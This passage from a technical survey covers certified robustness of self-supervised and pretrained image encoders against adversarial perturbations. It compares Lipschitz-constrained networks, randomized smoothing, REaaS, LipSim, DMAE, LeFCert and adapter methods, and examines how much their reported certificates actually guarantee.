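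Once such a network is trained, computing a certificate takes one run of it, with no noisy copies and no verifier. LipNeXt, which uses the third approach, reached a billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as Wang and Liu's largest encoder. But it is a classifier, and nobody appears to have trained a self-supervised encoder of that size this way.

A deterministic certificate can still be wrong if the software computes it incorrectly. The usual algorithm for computing a spectral norm approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues also cite an audit of GloRo, a well-known Lipschitz method, that found exploitable errors in its reference code. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58 even though attacks succeeded within that distance.

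Before LipSim, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to an unsupervised model in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, by limiting the Lipschitz constants of a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder turns an image into a bell-shaped distribution over short vectors, and its decoder reconstructs the image from a vector drawn at random from that distribution. The paper guarantees that, with at least a chosen probability, a small change to the image will move the reconstruction by no more than a chosen distance r. The guarantee is probabilistic because of the random draw, but it comes from a formula, not from sampling.

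The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, with three-layer networks and ten-number embeddings. Barrett and colleagues found that Lipschitz constants between about five and ten were useful. Smaller ones spoiled the reconstructions, and larger ones gave no more robustness than an ordinary VAE. Their formula covers image changes of up to about 0.22 when both constants are 5, the random noise has a total size of 0.1, the probability is 50% and r = 8. That is a weak guarantee, because a blank image is about 9 away from a typical handwritten digit when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are often loose.

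The guarantee concerns the reconstruction, but the method also provides a simple certificate for the representation. If the encoder's Lipschitz constant is 5, changing the image by 0.1 can move the centre of the encoder's output distribution by at most 0.5.

### Why transformers are harder

Large image encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 are usually transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector called a token. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. It calculates the weights from dot products between tokens, so changing one token changes both the values being averaged and their weights. Standard attention therefore has no Lipschitz constant.

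For example, suppose a layer's own weights are all 1 and its input is three single-number tokens, t, c and −c. When t is 0, the first token's new value is also 0 because the other two cancel. At that point, the new value changes with t at a rate of (1 + 2c²)/3, which is 1 when c is 1, 67 when c is 10 and 6,667 when c is 100. Since c can be arbitrarily large, the rate has no upper bound across all inputs.

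Pixel values are limited, so a trained transformer does have a finite Lipschitz constant on real images, but it can be enormous. Layer normalization, another standard component, rescales each token to a fixed spread, which greatly magnifies any token whose values are nearly equal. Implementations add a small number to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If that number is one millionth, a single normalization step can still stretch distances about a thousandfold, and a transformer has dozens of these steps.

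One replacement for dot-product attention computes the attention weights from squared distances, but its Lipschitz constant grows with the number of tokens. LipsFormer, a 2023 design, replaces every component of the transformer that lacks a Lipschitz constant. These changes have been more useful for stabilizing training than for certification. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

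Bound propagation could in principle work with attention, because it needs limits only for images near the original, but Wang and Liu tested only convolutional encoders. Attention's dot products and weighting step require their own linear bounds, which add slack in every layer. Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty because it treats the encoder as a black box.

### Distilling transformers into a Lipschitz encoder

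A developer can also keep the transformer as a teacher and train a different network to imitate it. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) does this with DreamSim, a system that measures how similar two images look to people. DreamSim compares images by cosine similarity, using the joined embeddings of three transformers: CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINO, which learned from images alone.

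The student, LipSim, has 20 convolutional and 7 linear layers, all of the SLL type. Ghazanfari and colleagues first trained it to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings of ImageNet photographs, without using the ImageNet labels. They then fine-tuned it on NIGHT, a dataset of human judgements about which of two variations of a reference image looks more like the reference. The first stage needs no human labels beyond any used to train DreamSim, but the second is supervised.

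LipSim has to scale its embeddings to length one without breaking the Lipschitz limit. Scaling up a vector of length 0.1 would stretch distances tenfold, but scaling down vectors longer than one never increases distances. The network therefore adds a fixed vector to every embedding to make it longer, and abstains if the length is still below one. It never abstained on NIGHT. But if the added vector is long, it becomes a large common component of every embedding, and the same bound on how far an embedding can move gives less protection.

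An ℓ2 change of size ε in an image can move its LipSim embedding by at most ε, so a change of 0.5 can turn the embedding by at most 29 degrees. The general bound for averaging an encoder's output over noise gives the same limit at σ = 0.8, but only for the exact average.

The same limit gives a certified radius for each choice between two variations, x₀ and x₁:

R = (difference between their cosine distances from the reference) / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖,

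where f is the encoder. If the cosine distances are 0.30 and 0.20 and the embeddings of the two variations are 0.5 apart, the radius is 0.2. A standard Lipschitz formula divides by 2 instead, since two embeddings of length one can be that far apart, and would give only 0.05.

The table shows how often each system agrees with the human choice. The margin is a training setting that rewards LipSim for making its preferred variation clearly closer.

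| System | Clean agreement | Certified at 0.14 | at 0.28 | at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim (teacher) | 96.2% | none | none | none |
| LipSim, margin 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| LipSim, margin 0.4 | 83.3% | 65.4% | 43.7% | 21.1% |
| LipSim, margin 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

LipSim gives up 11 to 13 percentage points of clean agreement for its certificates. Results were similar when DINO or OpenCLIP alone was the teacher. Because there are only two possible answers, a rule that always picks the first variation would agree with people about half the time, and no attack on the reference image could change its answer. LipSim's certified figures are above this baseline at a radius of 0.14 but below it at 0.28 and 0.42.

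Attacks suggest that LipSim's encoder is much more robust than its certificates prove. Under an attack of size 0.5 on the reference image, DreamSim's agreement fell to 46.3%, while LipSim's was still 82.9%. At size 2, the figures were 0.9% and 72.2%. The LipSim version in this test appears to be the one with a margin of 0.2, which has a certified agreement of only 11.2% at size 0.42. Its true worst-case agreement at that size could be anywhere between 11% and about 83%, because the bound may be loose and a stronger attack might lower agreement further.

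Ghazanfari and colleagues also attacked the embeddings directly, using changes of size 1 on 500 ImageNet photographs. The average cosine distance between the embeddings of the original and altered images rose to about 0.6 for DreamSim but stayed close to zero for LipSim. LipSim's Lipschitz limit ensures that this distance can't exceed 0.5 for changes of that size. Their main tests cover similarity judgements and image retrieval, so it isn't clear how accurate a linear probe would be on LipSim's embeddings.

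## When does a guarantee about the encoder protect a task built on it?

A client who wants a guarantee about labels needs two conditions to hold. Let h(x) be the encoder's embedding of image x. First, the client's own classifier, or "head", must give the same answer for every embedding less than some distance R_F from h(x). Second, every change to x smaller than R must move the embedding by less than R_F. If both hold, no change smaller than R can alter the label, because the head gives the same answer for the altered embedding as for h(x).

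If the encoder has a Lipschitz constant L, then R = R_F/L. A certificate for x alone also works, since the argument doesn't involve distant images. The radius R is a lower limit on the size of the perturbation an attacker needs, which is the kind of limit a client wants. Wang and Liu's link from encoder to classifier gives at best an upper limit.

Rescaling the embeddings multiplies R_F and L by the same factor and leaves R unchanged, so neither R_F nor L is very informative without the other. Training an encoder to have a smaller L therefore helps only if the distances between classes shrink proportionally less than L does.

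### Measuring the margin

A linear probe gives each class c the score w_c·z + b_c, where z is the embedding. Shifting the embedding by v changes the winning class y's lead over class j by (w_y − w_j)·v. This is never larger than the length of w_y − w_j times the length of v, so class j can't overtake y until the shift reaches the lead divided by ‖w_y − w_j‖. The margin is the smallest such distance over all the other classes:

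R_F = min over j of (score of y − score of j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖.

Suppose a probe gives an image the scores 2.0 for "cat", 1.7 for "fox" and 1.4 for "dog". The weight difference has length 0.5 between cat and fox and 1.5 between cat and dog. Fox is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 away and dog is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 away, so R_F is 0.4, and the class with the second-highest score isn't the one that sets the limit. If the encoder's output is averaged over noise with σ = 0.5, its Lipschitz constant is about 1.6, and the certified radius for the label is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. (The client only has an estimate of the averaged embedding, so it should subtract an allowance for sampling error from the 0.4 first.)

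A nearest-prototype head, such as the few-shot classifier of Pautov and colleagues, picks the class with the closest prototype. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, use the margin

R_F = (d⁻ − d⁺) / 2,

where d⁺ is the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. A shift of size s can lengthen d⁺ by at most s and shorten d⁻ by at most s, so the order can't change before s reaches half the difference. This works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

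For Euclidean distance, the embedding's exact distance to the plane midway between two prototypes is usually larger than half the difference between its distances to the prototypes. In the earlier few-shot example, those distances are 0.5 and 0.9, so half the difference is 0.2, but the plane is 0.35 away. The two values are equal when the embedding lies on the line segment between the prototypes.

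With more than two classes, a program has to apply the exact formula to every rival class and take the smallest result, because the nearest rival prototype may not give the nearest boundary. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, the image's embedding is 0, and its own class has a prototype at 1. Two rival classes have prototypes at 1.1 and −1.2. The boundary with the nearer rival is at 1.05, but the boundary with the farther one is at −0.1, so a shift of 0.1 can change the label. The few-shot formula of Pautov and colleagues uses only the two nearest prototypes, so it can overstate the radius in tasks with more than two classes. Half the difference between the embedding's distances to its two nearest prototypes is 0.05 here, which is a safe radius.

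### Why the rule can be far too cautious

The rule assumes that the attacker can push the embedding by the full amount the Lipschitz constant allows, in whichever direction harms the client most. Real encoders stretch some directions more than others. For example, an encoder that maps a two-pixel image (x₁, x₂) to the embedding (2x₁, 0.5x₂) has a Lipschitz constant of 2. If one client's boundary is 0.3 away along the first embedding coordinate and another's is 0.3 away along the second, the rule gives both a radius of 0.15. That radius is exact for the first client, but the second client's label stays the same under any pixel change smaller than 0.6, because the encoder halves changes to x₂.

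A failure of the rule doesn't mean that an attack exists. Computing the radius for the encoder and head together can recover the difference, but the result then holds only for that head, and the computation requires access to both networks.

For a linear probe, the client could send its weight differences to the encoder's owner, who could append them to the encoder as an extra linear layer and bound the score gaps directly. This accounts for the direction in which the embedding moves, but it reveals the client's classifier.

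### A certified encoder as a cloud service

REaaS ("robust encoder as a service"), a system by Qu and colleagues, applies the rule where the encoder and the head have different owners. In an ordinary encoder service, the client sends an image and receives an embedding. The client can't run bound propagation because it can't see the encoder's weights. It can smooth the encoder and its own head together, but each noisy copy requires a query. In the main experiments, this meant 100,000 queries per test image and 25 per training image (one for each pass through the training data).

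REaaS offers a second interface besides the one that returns embeddings. A client certifies a label in three steps:

1. It sends the image and receives the embedding.
2. It computes R_F for its own head, with any certification method it likes. It can run CROWN, the bound-propagation method, on the head alone, or add noise to the embedding and take a majority vote of the head's answers.
3. It sends the image and R_F to the second interface and receives a certified image radius R.

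Each training image takes one query, and each test image takes two. The server's work per test image fell from about 73 seconds to about one second.

The server finds R by binary search between 0 and 10. For each candidate radius r, it runs CROWN on the encoder to compute lower and upper bounds on each embedding coordinate when the image changes by up to r. It takes the larger deviation from the original value for each coordinate and computes the Euclidean norm of these deviations. If the norm is below R_F, r is safe. After about 14 rounds, the search has narrowed the radius to within 0.001, and the server returns the largest value that passed.

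The total can be far too large because each coordinate is bounded separately. If an encoder returned a 256-number image unchanged, a change of size r would move the embedding by r, but the server would calculate a movement of 16r and return a radius 16 times too small. Qu and colleagues prove that their bounds on the individual coordinates are tight for a single linear layer, but that doesn't make the total tight. A valid upper bound on the encoder's Lipschitz constant would give the exact answer in this example. A server could compute both radii and return the larger.

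The second contribution is a way of training the encoder. Qu and colleagues add a penalty to MoCo's usual contrastive loss. The penalty is proportional to the product of the spectral norms of all the layers, which discourages the encoder from stretching distances. The estimates of the norms can be too low, but this can't invalidate a certificate, because the server uses the norms only in training and computes radii with CROWN.

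The networks are small. The encoder has four convolutional layers and one linear layer, with about 0.55 million parameters in total. It takes images of 32 by 32 pixels and produces 256 outputs. The client's head has two hidden layers of 256 units. The table gives the average certified radius for encoders trained without labels on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs, and then used for three other datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

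| Client's dataset | Whole system smoothed, MoCo | REaaS interfaces, MoCo | REaaS interfaces, RoCL | REaaS interfaces, spectral-norm training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.157 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.171 |
| SVHN | 0.226 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.275 |
| STL10 | 0.134 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.143 |

In the last three columns, the client smoothed its head by adding noise to embeddings. Certifying the head with CROWN instead gave the spectral-norm encoder radii of 0.138, 0.258 and 0.090.

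On SVHN the penalty raised the radius 25-fold, from 0.011 to 0.275. But a client who uses an ordinary MoCo encoder and smooths the whole system already gets 0.226. Compared with that alternative, the radius is 22% larger on SVHN, 9% on CIFAR10 and 7% on STL10, but the client needs far fewer queries.

The low figures for MoCo under the REaaS interfaces could mean that the encoder is fragile when used without noise, or that CROWN's bounds on it are loose. Training against attacks barely raised RoCL's figures, which suggests that loose bounds are at least partly responsible. Wang and Liu's adversarially trained encoders did much better with CROWN, but their guarantee requires a bound on only one number, whereas the REaaS server has to combine bounds on 256.

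Qu and colleagues also gave a client full access to the encoder, to measure how much radius is lost by certifying the encoder and head separately. CROWN on the two networks together gave average radii of 0.157 for CIFAR10, 0.286 for SVHN and 0.102 for STL10, so certifying them separately lost 10% to 12% of the radius. With smoothing, where the client could also fine-tune the encoder on noisy images, the loss was 5% to 9%. For networks of this size, the rule's caution therefore reduces the radius only modestly. Nobody has shown the same for a deep encoder, where CROWN's bounds would be much looser.

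A change of 0.275 spread evenly over a 32 by 32 colour image alters each colour value by about 1.3 grey levels. The radius also depends on the size of the client's images. When Qu and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR10 images to 64 by 64 pixels, the average radius with CROWN rose from 0.138 to 0.303, because the server shrinks each image before encoding it, which also shrinks the attacker's change.

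The paper shows clean accuracy only in plots, without exact figures. The closest figures it gives come from a test of whether the second interface makes the encoder easier to steal. A classifier built on a stolen copy of the Tiny-ImageNet encoder got 62.3% of CIFAR10 images right, and between 59.4% and 63.4% when the thief also had access to the second interface. The original encoder's accuracy is probably not far from that, while a probe on a large pretrained encoder reaches about 95%. A stronger penalty lowered clean accuracy further.

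It is also unclear whether the average radii leave out misclassified images or count them as zero, because the paper's two definitions conflict. At 62% accuracy, leaving them out would make an average 1.6 times as large as counting them as zero.

### Adding noise after the encoder

REaaS's smoothed heads are fast because the noise is added after the encoder. The encoder runs once, and only the small head has to process thousands of noisy copies. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) had used the same idea inside a single classifier in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*. They split the network in two, smoothed the second part in the usual way, and divided the resulting radius by the Lipschitz constant of the first part.

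To keep the Lipschitz constant at 1, they built the first part from orthogonal convolutions, which preserve the length of every vector. They replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups and also preserves lengths. A ResNet's shortcut connections add a block's input to its output, which could double distances, so they replaced the sum with a weighted average. With a constant of 1, a radius in the embedding space is also a valid radius for the image, so no search or verifier is necessary.

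The table shows how results on CIFAR10 change for a ResNet18 with σ = 0.25 as more of the network is made orthogonal. The second column comes from a separate model trained without noise.

| Share of network orthogonal | Accuracy, trained without noise | Accuracy, smoothed | Average certified radius | Seconds per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (noise on the image) | 93.2% | 80.8% | 0.472 | 11.2 |
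| 5/18 | 91.3% | 79.7% | 0.475 | 10.4 |
| 9/18 | 86.9% | 77.6% | 0.444 | 7.9 |
| 13/18 | 79.4% | 71.3% | 0.387 | 6.1 |

Making half the network orthogonal cuts the time by about 30% and lowers smoothed accuracy by 3 points. Making more of it orthogonal saves less time and lowers accuracy more. Zeng and colleagues suggest that deep stacks of orthogonal layers are hard to train and limit what the network can express.

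On ImageNet, with 16/34 of the network orthogonal, the time per certificate fell from 100 to 48 seconds at σ = 0.25, and the average radius fell from 0.654 to 0.532. These radii may not be in the usual units. With noise of σ = 1 added to the image, the ordinary network had an accuracy of 69.2% and an average radius of 2.12, while the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues had 44% and 0.863 at the same nominal noise. Standard ImageNet preprocessing divides pixel values by about 0.225. If Zeng and colleagues added their noise after that step, then in the usual units their σ = 1 is about 0.225 and their radius of 2.12 is about 0.48, almost the same as the average radius Cohen and colleagues found at σ = 0.25. The comparison between Zeng and colleagues' own two networks would still be valid.

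The whole network was trained with labels, so its first part is an encoder only in a loose sense. The result is relevant to self-supervised encoders because it shows how much replacing verification with a guarantee built into the layers affects time and accuracy.

LASSI, a 2022 method by Peychev and colleagues, uses noise in both the encoder and the classifier. It is designed for individual fairness, which requires a classifier to treat similar people alike. A generative model turns a face photograph into a code, and moving the code in one direction changes a single attribute, such as apparent age or skin tone, but largely preserves the rest of the face. LASSI counts faces as similar if their codes lie within a set distance of the original along that direction.

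Center smoothing bounds how far the smoothed encoder's embeddings of these similar faces can lie from its embedding of the original, and ordinary randomized smoothing of the classifier gives its certified radius, R_F. If the bound is smaller than R_F, all the similar faces get the same label as the original. Both the bound and the radius are estimated by sampling, so either can be wrong, and the probability that the combined certificate fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. For example, if the encoder's bound fails with probability 1% and the classifier's radius with probability 0.1%, the combined certificate fails with probability at most 1.1%.

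Peychev and colleagues report increases of up to 90% in certified individual fairness, with little effect on accuracy. The composition is sound, but it only protects against changes along a direction in the generator's latent code. The guarantee doesn't cover faces the generator can't produce or small arbitrary changes to pixels.

### When the attacker alters the examples

In few-shot classification, an attacker may tamper with the labelled examples instead of the test image. The rule still applies, but this attack changes the classification head, so protection depends on how far the examples' stored embeddings can move before the prediction changes.

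LeFCert, the method in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, classifies images using CLIP-type models. Its basic form assumes an attacker who knows the model and the data and can arbitrarily replace up to T of the labelled images or their labels. The default task has five classes with ten examples each. For each class, LeFCert measures the distances from the test image's embedding to the ten examples, discards the four largest and four smallest, and adds the remaining two. It then adds a term based on the class's text description, such as "a photo of a dog". This term is the test image's distance from the description multiplied by a trimmed average of the examples' distances from the description. LeFCert predicts the class with the lowest total.

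Trimming tolerates up to four altered examples in a class. With five, at least one altered distance can remain after trimming, and the basic method certified nothing. This limit does not depend on any bound on the encoder, because the attacker can put an altered example's embedding anywhere.

The variant LeFCert-L does need a guarantee about the encoder. It assumes the attacker changes each altered image by at most 0.1 in ℓ2 norm, and it averages the encoder's output over noise with σ = 1. The averaged encoder has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.8, so an altered example's embedding moves by at most 0.08. LeFCert-LD adds a diffusion denoiser. The table gives certified accuracy on Tiered-ImageNet, a few-shot benchmark drawn from ImageNet.

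| Altered examples | Basic LeFCert, any change | LeFCert-L, changes up to 0.1 | LeFCert-LD, changes up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 84% | 96% |
| 1 | 96% | 66% | 94% |
| 3 | 92% | 42% | 74% |
| 5 | 0% | 20% | 62% |
| 7 | 0% | 8% | 48% |
| 9 | 0% | 4% | 28% |

With three altered examples, the basic method certifies more images than LeFCert-LD, even against a much stronger attacker. The encoder's certificate helps only when the attacker alters more examples than trimming can handle. With seven altered examples on CIFAR-FS, LeFCert-LD certified only 6% of images.

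The limit of 0.1 is also very small for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. In an ordinary image file, where each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, it lets the attacker change about 650 of the 150,528 values by one level. Published attacks typically change every value by several levels.

These figures rest on only 50 test images, one per class in each of ten random tasks. The 48% is therefore 24 images, and a larger test could plausibly give anywhere from 34% to 62%. The program also estimates each smoothed embedding from 1,000 noisy copies, which can leave a typical error of up to 0.03. Its algorithm allows only for the attacker's 0.08, but a strict certificate would have to cover both. Running LeFCert-LD on the ten tasks took about an hour, compared with 5.5 seconds for the basic method.

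Another variant, LeFCert-C, applies when an attacker must use the same altered examples against many test images. Certificates computed for one image at a time allow for an attacker who chooses the worst examples for each image separately. With four altered examples, certifying 500 test images together raised certified accuracy on Tiered-ImageNet from 71% to 85%. Clean accuracy stays the same because the classifier is unchanged.

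None of these variants covers a change to the test image. LeFCert-L could probably be extended to cover one, since the same Lipschitz constant limits how far the test image's embedding can move. However, every distance in the score would then change simultaneously, and the certified accuracy would fall.

### Certificates with the encoder's half missing

Khan and colleagues state the rule R = R_F/L as a theorem and then train encoders to have a small L. Their program makes a neighbour of each training image by adding Gaussian noise, and penalizes the encoder if the two embeddings are more than L times as far apart as the two images. They train the encoder and a linear head together, using labels. They then freeze the encoder and fit two other heads to it, a support vector machine (a linear classifier chosen for its wide margin) and a prototype classifier.

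The penalty discourages stretching but doesn't prevent it. With a target of L = 0.032, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded the limit at the end of training. The average stretch on CIFAR-10 was 0.081. Khan and colleagues therefore call their robustness empirical and don't claim R_F/L as a certified radius.

Even a perfect score on random neighbours would be weak evidence. Suppose an encoder responds only to changes along one direction in pixel space. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a random change typically has only about 1/55 of its length along that direction. If the encoder's true Lipschitz constant were 1.8, the sampled pairs would show a stretch of around 0.032, but an attacker would change the image along the sensitive direction.

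Lipschitz training helped most against attacks on MNIST, the easiest dataset. When the attacker could change every pixel by 0.2, the prototype classifier with Lipschitz training kept about 53% accuracy, while all the classifiers without it fell to nearly zero. On CIFAR-10, an attack that looks for the smallest harmful change needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.194 against the prototype classifier, with or without Lipschitz training. Lipschitz training also lowered the prototype classifier's clean accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

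The paper also reports that its preliminary tests mistakenly used an attack designed to increase the whole training loss, including the Lipschitz penalty. This made the attack less effective at changing the label, so the classifiers looked far more robust than they were.

Other work deliberately leaves the encoder out of the guarantee. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) certifies robustness to changes of meaning, such as a different shape, style or setting. The method uses the plane containing the embeddings of two captions, for example "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". It splits the image's embedding into a part in this plane and a part perpendicular to it. It then rotates the part in the plane towards the second caption's embedding, keeps the perpendicular part fixed, and checks when the predicted class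 changes.

The classifier picks the class whose caption has the highest dot product with the image's embedding. Along this path, the difference between two classes' dot products equals A cos φ + B sin φ + C, where φ is the angle of rotation and A, B and C are constants. A program can therefore solve for the exact angles at which the label changes, without sampling or loose bounds. In one example, with the path rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the prediction is "gyoza" up to 0.77 and "samosa" after that.

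That is a complete certificate for the path, but it gives no radius in pixels. A change to the pixels can push the embedding in any of hundreds of directions, nearly all of which leave the path, so the label might stay the same throughout the rotation and still change after a tiny step off the path. Computing R_F for the captions, which act as a linear probe, would cover every direction. But the client still wouldn't know how small a pixel change moves the embedding by R_F, and couldn't work it out from the geometry of the embeddings. An R_F of 0.1 gives an image radius of 0.1 if the encoder's Lipschitz constant is 1, but only 0.0001 if the constant is 1,000.

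Yang and colleagues address a different problem, which pixel certificates don't solve either. Folding a gyoza into a triangle changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, a change far larger than any ℓ2 radius that current methods can certify. How well their certificate describes a real triangular gyoza depends on whether the image's embedding lies near the path between the captions, and they test this by experiment.

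## What is gained by certifying only the final classifier?

Most researchers who combine self-supervised encoders with certification attach a classifier to the encoder, apply randomized smoothing to the combined model and certify the winning label, without bounding the embedding. This avoids much of the conservatism of separate guarantees for the encoder and the classifier, because changes in the embedding affect the vote only if they change the predicted label.

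The tradeoff is that the certificate covers only one classifier, not those that other clients build on the same encoder. A client that fine-tunes the encoder no longer even shares a network with the others.

Each new task also needs its own certificates, which normally means running the whole network again on 10,000 or more noisy copies of every image. If the encoder is frozen, the embeddings of the noisy copies don't depend on the head, so a program can store them and run only the new head for each task. For 768-number embeddings, 10,000 copies take about 31 megabytes per image. The usual error rate still applies to each new head, as long as nobody chose the head by looking at the stored noise. However, most of the best results depend on fine-tuning the encoder for each task, which rules out reusing the embeddings.

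### What pretraining adds to ordinary smoothing

On STL10, Liu and colleagues compared their smoothed, fine-tuned CLIP encoder with a smoothed ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The two were about equally accurate on unaltered images, at 61.2% and 61.0%, but the average certified radius over correctly classified images was 1.482 for CLIP and 0.625 for the ResNet.

For smoothing, fine-tuning CLIP worked much better than freezing it and training a linear probe, but the two gave similar results for bagging, a defence against tampering with the training data. Bagging trains many classifiers on small random subsets of the labelled images and takes a vote, so a few altered images can influence only a few of the votes. With a linear probe on CLIP, the average number of altered training images that bagging could tolerate rose from 2.8 to 68.8. Fine-tuning probably mattered more for smoothing because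 smoothing gives the encoder noisy images, which a frozen encoder may never have learned to handle, while bagging gives it clean ones.

### Learning to remove noise before seeing labels

Wu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Denoising Masked Autoencoders Help Robust Classification*, tried to prepare the encoder for noise during self-supervised training. Their method, DMAE, extends the masked autoencoder:

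1. The program adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to an image, divides it into 196 patches and hides three quarters of them.
2. The encoder, a vision transformer, processes the 49 noisy patches that remain.
3. A decoder reconstructs the clean image. The loss covers every patch, whereas an ordinary masked autoencoder is scored only on the hidden ones, because DMAE must also learn to clean the visible patches.

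Wu and colleagues trained encoders on ImageNet's 1.28 million images without their labels. They trained ViT-Base, which has 87 million parameters, for 1,100 passes through the data, and ViT-Large, which has 304 million, for 1,600. They then discarded the decoder, added a linear layer, and fine-tuned the whole encoder on noisy images with their labels.

The fine-tuning loss, which comes from earlier work on smoothed classifiers, has three terms. The first rewards correct labels on noisy copies of an image, the second penalizes predictions that differ between those copies, and the third penalizes unconfident predictions. All three help increase the correct label's share of the vote, which increases the certified radius.

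The table shows ImageNet results for ViT-Base at σ = 0.5, separating the contribution of the self-supervised encoder from that of fine-tuning. MAE is the ordinary masked autoencoder.

| Encoder | Trained with labels | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Linear layer only | 13.3% | 6.9% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| DMAE | Linear layer only | 26.4% | 16.7% | 10.6% | 5.1% |
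| MAE | Everything | 72.0% | 64.1% | 55.9% | 46.2% |
| DMAE | Everything | 73.0% | 64.8% | 57.9% | 47.8% |

Learning to remove noise roughly doubles a frozen encoder's accuracy, but after fine-tuning the advantage shrinks to between 0.7 and 2 points. An encoder that was almost useless under this noise can therefore support a strong label certificate once it has been trained on noisy, labelled images, so the certificate is weak evidence of how stable the original embeddings were.

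The frozen encoders do better with less noise. At σ = 0.25, the noise level DMAE was trained to remove, its linear probe reached a certified accuracy of 58.7% at radius 0 and 45.3% at radius 0.5, compared with 32.5% and 13.3% for MAE. Full fine-tuning of DMAE gave 78.1% and 69.6%. The probe figures may understate what a frozen encoder can do, because Wu and colleagues list only resizing and cropping as changes to the probe's training images. If the linear layer was trained without noisy embeddings, it is unlikely to have learned to classify them.

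The fine-tuning loss mattered more than the denoising task. With ViT-Large at σ = 0.5, switching from plain training on noisy images to the three-term loss raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 45.8% to 53.7%.

Wu and colleagues continued the self-supervised training for 50 passes over the CIFAR-10 images before fine-tuning. Their classifier reached a certified accuracy of 67.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 37.7% at 1.0. An earlier classifier with 1.7 million parameters, trained from scratch with the same three-term loss, reached 58.1% and 37.8%. The self-supervised encoder was fifty times the size, but it improved certified accuracy only at the smaller radius.

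### Putting a denoiser in front

A denoiser can clean each noisy copy of an image before an ordinary classifier labels it, so nobody has to retrain the classifier. Salman and colleagues tried this in 2020 with purpose-built denoisers and certified 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini and colleagues used an off-the-shelf diffusion model as the denoiser and a BEiT-Large transformer as the classifier. BEiT learns without labels by predicting hidden patches, but a BEiT classifier has also been trained with labels.

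According to Wu and colleagues, this combination reached 82.8% accuracy at radius 0 and 71.1% at radius 0.5, where no earlier smoothed classifier had exceeded 57%. The advantage shrank under heavy noise. At σ = 1.0, accuracy was 60.0% at radius 0 and 29.5% at radius 2.0, while DMAE's ViT-Large reached 65.7% and 41.5%. When noise hides most of the image, the denoiser has to fill in missing detail, and a classifier not trained on denoised images may misclassify the result.

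The method also requires a lot of computation, because a diffusion model with 552 million parameters has to process every noisy copy before a classifier with 305 million does. Two later methods, DensePure and DiffSmooth, require even more. DensePure denoises each copy in several steps and can repeat the process to take a vote. DiffSmooth adds a second, smaller round of noise to each cleaned copy and votes over the results.

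### Adapters on a frozen encoder

*Certifying Adapters* (Deng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) keeps the pretrained network's weights fixed and trains a small addition to it, along with a new linear layer. For transformers, it uses low-rank adapters. In a transformer the size of ViT-Base, a 768 by 768 matrix has about 590,000 weights. A rank-4 adapter adds to that matrix the product of two thin matrices with 6,144 weights in total. Across the network, the adapters have roughly 0.2 million parameters. The method trains them to classify noisy images correctly, which requires labels.

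On ImageNet, the ViT-Base version certified 71.8% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 53.6% at 1.0. DMAE's ViT-Base reached 69.6% and 57.9%, but fine-tuning changed all of its weights. Adapting a frozen network to noise therefore takes few new weights. Other clients can also still run the original encoder by switching the adapter off, although the certificate doesn't cover that use.

Each adapter works well only at the noise level it was trained on. An ImageNet adapter trained at σ = 0.25 was correct on 75.8% of test images at that level, but on 37.5% at σ = 0.5 and 0.2% at σ = 1.0. Deng and colleagues also combined three adapters, one for each level, and fine-tuned them together. The combination was correct on 73.3%, 62.8% and 41.7% of images at the three levels, a few points below the adapter trained for each level.

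Deng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results call for more caution. They report 92.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 with a ViT-Base network, while the other methods in the comparison reach between 32% and 38%. The gap could be explained by measuring the radius on enlarged images. ViT-Base normally takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a CIFAR-10 image has to be made seven times as wide and high, which turns each pixel into a block of 49. If the noise is added after enlarging, the network can average it within each block and reduce it to about a seventh. A radius of 1.0 on the enlarged image would then correspond to only about 0.14 on the original. Deng and colleagues don't state whether they added the noise before or after enlarging.

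The results with convolutional networks also look unusually good. Adding an adapter to the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network of Cohen and colleagues raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 23.0% to 62.0%. But the adapter was the convolutional part of a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, while the frozen network has 1.7 million. Much of the gain may come from training a second, larger classifier.

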